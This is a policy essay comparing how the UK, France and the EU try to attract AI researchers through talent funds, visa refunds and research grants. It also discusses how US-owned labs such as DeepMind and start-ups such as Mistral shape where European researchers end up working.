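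The fund has clearer goals. The government's *Leading lights of UK research spearhead search for world's best talent* set a target of 60 to 80 researchers, counting team leaders and members, which works out at £675,000 to £900,000 each. Twelve universities and research institutes share the fund equally over five years, and it pays for research, relocation and visas, including visas for family members. University College London and Edinburgh, both strong in AI, are not among the twelve. When critics questioned the selection, the science department said it had used measurable criteria about each institution's track record, according to Times Higher Education's *Global Talent Fund ‘formula’ questioned as heavy hitters miss out*.

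By June 2026 the fund had announced 18 recruits. The January and June announcements name 14 of them, of whom six came from American universities, including Stanford and Yale, and none came from a technology company. Their fields range from immunology to offshore wind. Only three of their descriptions mention AI, one of them as a tool for improving energy systems. So far the fund has done little to compete with US industry for AI researchers.

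The £25 million Turing AI Global Fellowships are much closer to that aim. Each can provide up to £5 million over five years for a leading academic to build an AI team in Britain. The maximum award is worth £1 million a year, compared with about C$114,000 for a Canadian chair, but the fund could pay for only five awards of that size.

In January 2026 the government also promised to refund visa fees for selected researchers in AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. The campaign group CaSE welcomed this in *The UK must lower immigration costs for all researchers*, but objected that the refunds would reach only a small part of the research sector and would probably not cover the healthcare surcharge.

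The later schemes partly answer the second objection. Companies backed by Sovereign AI, a state venture fund, can each bring in up to ten people on fast-tracked visas, with a promised decision within one working day. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) estimates the saving at £3,000 to £14,000 a person. The official terms of the *Sovereign AI Visa Reimbursement Scheme* cover the surcharge, but the company is repaid only after the recruit starts work. A separate scheme for fast-growing companies refunds up to £5,000 per hire and £25,000 per company a year, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen.

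In August 2026 the government added more than 100 research-intensive companies to the organisations that can host researchers on the Global Talent visa's grant-based route. Erdoğan, in *Global Talent Visa Expansion*, called this a closer alignment of immigration, research and growth policy. As Capital Law's *Global Talent Visa Update* explains, the recruit must make a critical contribution to research that an approved funder supports, so the route does not cover a company's ordinary hiring. Foreign companies can also be hosts. An earlier expansion, announced in *More leading researchers brought to the UK*, included IBM, one of the six US firms whose recruitment of academics Miserocchi and colleagues studied.

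### Google DeepMind

Maya could use either visa to work for Google DeepMind. She would then count as a success for British immigration policy while working for the kind of company Britain is supposedly competing with. MacroPolo's data on employers suggest that this is common in Europe.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind kept its headquarters in London and grew from fewer than 100 people to well over 1,000. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind paid for a professorship of machine learning at Cambridge.

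Google's money made much of this possible. DeepMind lost more than £400 million in 2019 alone, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. Few British investors would have accepted such losses, so DeepMind might have been a much smaller company without the sale.

Britain lost ownership and control of DeepMind. The value of the lab's later work went mainly to Alphabet's shareholders, and Google's management could decide what it worked on. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its California-based AI group, and made the combined lab responsible for Gemini, the models behind many of Google's products. Alphabet showed that it would shut a DeepMind site to save money when it closed the Edmonton office the same year, though the London headquarters is much harder to replace.

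A US owner can also restrict where researchers go next. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind contracts barred some UK staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. Google said it used such clauses selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, wrote that staff contacted him every week in despair over the clauses, though Microsoft was a rival that wanted to hire such people. California generally refuses to enforce these clauses, while English courts can uphold them if they are reasonable. The clauses may slow departures to American rivals, but they can also keep an experienced researcher out of a British start-up for up to a year.

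Defenders of US-owned labs reply that the labs train people who go on to start British companies. Simon Kohl, for example, worked on AlphaFold before starting Latent Labs in London to design proteins with AI. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, also in London. Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, came out of DeepMind too, but it is weaker support for the argument because it belongs to Alphabet.

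Other former DeepMind staff built their companies in the US. Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI in California in 2022 and moved to Microsoft two years later with most of its staff. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of DeepMind's early engineers, co-founded Reflection AI in New York. Well-known founders are a poor sample of the people who leave DeepMind, most of whom take another job. To find out whether DeepMind supplies British companies or mainly American ones, someone would have to trace all its former London staff, including those who joined the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic.

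## France and the European Union: grants for researchers who come or return

France and the European Union use grants to attract researchers, while Britain charges them for a visa and has only recently begun paying some of them to come. The French and EU grants mostly pay for equipment, students and staff in the first few years after a move, and reach researchers through universities and public institutes. The concern behind these grants is much older than the present US administration.

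### The European worry

The worry is that Europe trains good AI researchers but cannot match the pay, computing power or capital available to them in the United States. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the shortage of capital for growing technology companies a central theme of his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Kiorri reports in *The AI brain drain*, an article for Euronews, that Europe has about 30% more AI talent per head than the US, but comparable AI jobs typically pay 30% to 70% more in the US. Stock options are also rarer and less generous in Europe.

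*Is America's loss really Europe's gain?* (Candelon, Cavin and Zuluaga Martínez, 2025) reports that associate professors in Europe earn half as much as those at top US institutions, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Leading American AI institutions also receive twice as much public grant money for computer science as their European counterparts. Between 2019 and 2024, AI companies in the EU raised a tenth as much venture capital as those in the US.

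None of this establishes a brain drain. By Kiorri's main migration measure, Europe still gained a net total of about 26,000 tech workers in 2024, down from 52,000 in 2022. It could be losing senior staff to California while gaining more junior staff from elsewhere, which would be a problem, but a narrower one than a brain drain. Some of the people who leave one European country also move to another. In 2023 Switzerland and several smaller countries attracted about 18% of the AI professionals who moved within Europe, mainly from France, Germany and Italy.

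Badaoui (2026) calculates that France keeps only 31% of the researchers who complete graduate degrees there in natural language processing, the field behind large language models, while Germany keeps 61% and the UK 60%. The calculation, published in *Mobilité des chercheurs et restrictions américaines*, a paper for the French think tank Ifri, uses data from an Australian research institute. MacroPolo, which looked at AI research more broadly, found that France had become notably better at keeping its researchers. France may be losing people in the specialism that US companies want most without doing badly in AI as a whole.

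### From the Villani report to the AI clusters

The French effort began in March 2018 with a report to the government by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Villani called for France to at least double researchers' starting salaries, warning that young people would otherwise stop choosing public research. The report also proposed a network of AI institutes and easier movement between universities and companies. President Macron responded with a €1.5 billion strategy. He also promised to let public researchers spend up to 50% of their time working with a company, instead of 20%, and a 2019 law made this change.

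Similar arrangements let Hinton and Sutton keep their Canadian professorships. The idea of raising pay made less progress. A 2020 law guaranteed new permanent researchers at least twice the minimum wage, or about €37,000 a year before deductions at the time. In 2024 another government commission was still calling for an "AI exception" to public pay rules, with salaries for AI researchers starting at €80,000.

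In 2019 the government chose four AI institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, and in 2023 it opened a competition to turn them and other centres into larger "AI clusters" for research and teaching. France's National Research Agency (ANR) ran the competition and described it in *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt IA Cluster*. The four existing institutes applied directly. Other groups sent 16 letters of intent, eight of which led to full proposals. An international committee heard every finalist and recommended nine clusters, including the four original institutes.

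During the selection, the government cut the budget from €500 million to €360 million and shortened the projects from seven years to five. Annual funding therefore stayed almost the same, at about €72 million, or €8 million for an average cluster. The shorter duration matters for attracting people because a researcher deciding whether to move a family wants to know that the money will last.

The clusters were selected partly for their ability to attract French and foreign talent, but their best-known promises concern training and companies. According to News Tank Education & Recherche's *IA Cluster de Paris à Nice les premiers projets lauréats détaillés* (2024), the Toulouse cluster planned to train 450 specialists a year, and the one at Université PSL in Paris hoped to help create 50 companies by 2030. Neither promise covers whether the specialists or companies stay in France, a gap that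 also weakens Canada's evaluations.

The AI Faculty programme, which the government announced in February 2025, tries to recruit researchers more directly. Inria, the national research institute for computer science, runs it with 15 universities. According to Inria's *Choose France For Science/AI Faculty/AI'm in France* (2025), recruits get a permanent post and a three-year package to hire students, postdocs and engineers. They can be of any nationality and come from companies or universities, but they must already hold a permanent job outside France and are expected to settle in France permanently.

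The requirement of a permanent job fits the aim of hiring established leaders, but it excludes most doctoral students and postdocs, whom large US companies recruit heavily. A French postdoc at Stanford choosing between Google and a return to Paris would have to look for other funding.

### Choose France for Science

The broader scheme, Choose France for Science, opened in April 2025. Researchers working abroad must apply through a French university or institute, which agrees on a project with them and then asks the government to share the cost. The research ministry sets out the rules in *The Choose France for Science initiative* (2026). The total budget is €100 million, and the state pays up to half the cost of each project, with a limit of €2.5 million per researcher. The host institution, local authorities or private donors pay the rest, so a package can reach €5 million. Funding lasts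 two to three years, and recipients must apply for a major European or international grant before it ends.

By 19 January 2026, institutions had submitted 119 applications and the jury had approved 46. Of the recipients, 41 were coming from the US, including eight from Columbia University, which had lost much of its federal funding. Campus France's *Choose France for Science* reports 19 Americans and 13 French nationals, so the scheme also brings French researchers home. In June, The PIE News' *France strengthens push to become leading destination for global researchers* (2026) reported that around 60 researchers had moved from the US.

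Few of these awards went to AI research. The ministry's *Profil des 33 premiers lauréats* (2025) divides the first 33 recipients by field. Health research had the largest share, 37%, and no other field had more than 21%. "Digital technology and artificial intelligence", a category that also includes computing unrelated to AI, therefore had at most seven recipients. The ministry's *Profile of the first 46 recipients* (2026), published two months later, highlighted the appeal of climate research, so a surge in AI awards among the 13 additional recipients is unlikely.

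The later profile also shows that recipients came from universities, hospitals, public agencies and research institutes, not technology companies, and that Inria was not among the hosts. Some AI researchers may have gone to other French laboratories, and Inria was recruiting through its own programme. Even so, Choose France for Science has mainly competed with American universities and government agencies whose funding was under threat, and has hardly begun to compete with Google or Meta.

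It is also unclear how many recipients moved because of the grant. Damien Guironnet, a French chemist who spent twelve years at the University of Illinois, told CNRS Chimie's *Choose France for Science* that he was already preparing to return when the programme opened. A sabbatical in Switzerland had reminded him what he liked about living near his family, and he wanted to work in a more collaborative system. American funding problems strengthened his decision. The grant did help, by giving him equipment comparable to what he had in Illinois. He is one person, and not in AI, but his account shows why a count of arrivals overstates a programme's effect, because some recipients would have come anyway and the grant made their research easier once they arrived.

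### French visas in 2025

France issued 7.9% fewer long-term talent visas in 2025 than in 2024, according to provisional data cited by Interface. These figures cover companies as well as public research. The main cause was a 15.9% drop in visas for salaried workers, a category that includes technology staff. Visas in the skills and talent category, which covers scientists, rose by 1.4%. Badaoui reports that 5,063 scientists received talent visas in 2024, so growth at that rate would mean only about 70 more people.

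Changes to the rules make the individual categories harder to compare. A 2024 law merged six kinds of talent permit into two, according to Gisti, a French association that gives immigrants legal help. A decree on the permits followed in June 2025. But moving people between categories would not by itself reduce the total, so the overall fall is probably real.

Monaco Life's *Americans and Britons dominate non-EU residence permits as France tightens immigration rules* reports that talent visas for US nationals rose by 26%, an exception to the fall. The increase fits with the new interest in French research posts, but the figures don't identify AI researchers. They also exclude returning French citizens and arriving EU citizens, who don't need visas. The fall is therefore compatible with BCG's finding that France's share of AI movers grew slightly.

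Cost is unlikely to explain the decline. According to Badaoui, the French talent visa cost €225 in 2024, a small fraction of what Britain charges including its healthcare surcharge. The permit can last four years and lets family members work. Slow processing is a bigger obstacle, as the head of Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, acknowledged to The PIE News.

### Choose Europe

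In May 2025 Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched the EU's counterpart, Choose Europe for Science, at the Sorbonne in Paris. The EU first announced €500 million for 2025 to 2027. By February 2026 the figure was nearly €900 million, according to Nature's *Dozens of researchers will move to France from US following high-profile bid*. The same article reports that France awarded its 46 recipients more than €30 million in total, an average of at least €650,000 each, well below the maximum.

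The best-known EU grants come from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research in every field. Its standard grants last up to five years and are worth up to €1.5 million for researchers early in their careers, €2 million in mid-career and €2.5 million for senior researchers. Those moving from outside Europe could request up to €1 million more to set up a laboratory, and in 2025 the ERC doubled this supplement to €2 million. A senior professor leaving California could therefore receive up to €4.5 million. The ERC also announced larger grants of up to €7 million over seven years.

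An ERC grant could pay for a substantial team and some computing for an AI professor. It would do much less to raise the professor's own income, because the grants normally cover salaries at the host university's usual rates. Researchers from all disciplines compete for the grants, so an AI researcher has no special advantage over a historian or a biologist. Universities outside the EU can also host grant holders. British universities regained access to the grants in 2024, so some of the money can help the UK recruit.

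Semafor's *EU looks to poach US scientists amid research funding cuts* (2026) reported that research funding applications from people based in the US had more than doubled since President Trump's second term began. But many applicants will fail to win a grant, some will decline one, and others may be Europeans who had already planned to return. The increase is good evidence of interest among academics but provides little evidence about people in industry, who rarely apply for ERC grants.

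### Mistral and Yann LeCun's company

France's most visible successes with industry researchers have come from start-ups. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023 to build large language models. Mensch had worked in DeepMind's Paris office, and Lample and Lacroix in Meta's. They left US-owned labs without moving to another country, though people often describe them as having come back from American technology companies.

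Yann LeCun's case is closer to a return, though only a partial one. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was born near Paris, took his doctorate there and moved to North America in the late 1980s. He founded Facebook's AI research lab in 2013 and opened its Paris branch two years later. In late 2025 he left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which develops "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. The company is based in Paris and has a French chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, but it also planned offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. France gained a headquarters and research jobs, but it is less clear that LeCun moved back, since he kept his professorship at New York University.

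Critics who say the US-owned labs drained French research can point out that France had already paid for much of these founders' training. Mensch took his doctorate at Inria before joining DeepMind, and Lample studied at the École Polytechnique. At Meta, Lample and Lacroix helped build the first Llama language model, which belonged to a US company. Universities also had to compete with Meta and Google for the same small group of supervisors and students.

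However, Lample and Lacroix did their doctoral research at Meta's Paris lab under a French scheme that subsidises companies to employ doctoral students alongside a university supervisor. The lab gave them computing power that few French laboratories had, and experience building large models that no French company could then offer. Several colleagues from the Llama project later joined Mistral. Kyutai, a non-profit AI lab that opened in Paris in 2023 with about €300 million from private donors, also drew most of its founding team from American companies. Antoine Bordes, who co-chaired the committee that chose the AI clusters, had previously helped run Meta's AI research.

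The evidence for training is stronger in these cases because one can trace the people, their skills and their new employers. It does not show whether France gained overall, because the founders are only a few of the people who passed through the labs, as with DeepMind in London, and France might have built stronger university groups if the Paris labs had never opened. The cases do suggest that a US-owned lab is most useful to its host country when its staff can move on to other work there.

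Mistral could do that because it raised capital, much of it American in the early stages. The California firm Lightspeed led its first funding round of €105 million, although France's state investment bank also took part. In 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, invested €1.3 billion and became Mistral's largest shareholder. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026 from European, American and Asian investors. ASML's investment and the AMI Labs round were each far larger than the entire budget of Choose France for Science.

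### Grants, capital and jobs

The main argument against relying on grants is this difference in scale. Candelon and colleagues, two of whom work at BCG, argue that luring Europeans home is too small a remedy. About 60% of the world's top 2,000 AI researchers live in the US, but only a fifth of those, roughly 240 people, come from continental Europe. They estimate that even a return on a historic scale would close only half the gap between the EU's and the US's shares of top researchers.

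Giving all 240 the maximum French package of €5 million would cost €1.2 billion, not far above the current Choose Europe budget. Persuading them to return, and to stay after the package ends, would be harder than finding the money. Candelon and colleagues therefore want higher academic pay, closer links between universities and companies, a single European capital market and faster adoption of AI by European businesses, which would create jobs for specialists. They also urge Europe to recruit further east, because 85% of the foreign nationals in technical AI jobs at leading American labs come from China or India.

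Badaoui replies, in effect, that Europe has a rare opportunity and should use it before it passes. US policy has made researchers of all nationalities less certain of their future, while France and the EU can offer academic freedom and comparatively open immigration. In a poll by Nature in March 2025, 75% of the scientists who responded said they were considering leaving the US. Badaoui is cautious about this figure because people who consider leaving may not do so, and thinks it is too early to speak of an American brain drain. The opportunity could also shrink, because Congress has resisted the deepest cuts to US science.

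Badaoui surveyed recent graduates of a leading French master's programme in AI. About 69% no longer saw the US as an option because of its policies towards universities and immigrants. Yet among those who wanted to work abroad, the US was still the most common choice. None of them gave pay as a reason to stay in France. The survey had only 22 responses, too few to measure opinion among French AI graduates, but it suggests that discomfort with American politics does not cancel out better career prospects.

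The two positions differ mainly on timing. Badaoui also wants higher salaries and more private investment, and notes that Europe has no technology giants that could hire researchers leaving American industry. But capital markets take years to reform, whereas a grant can reach someone who has just lost funding in New York. That is a good reason to offer grants now, provided that permanent posts and research money follow. The French government weakened its own efforts in 2025 by cutting €493 million from the research budget, almost five times what it set aside for Choose France for Science.
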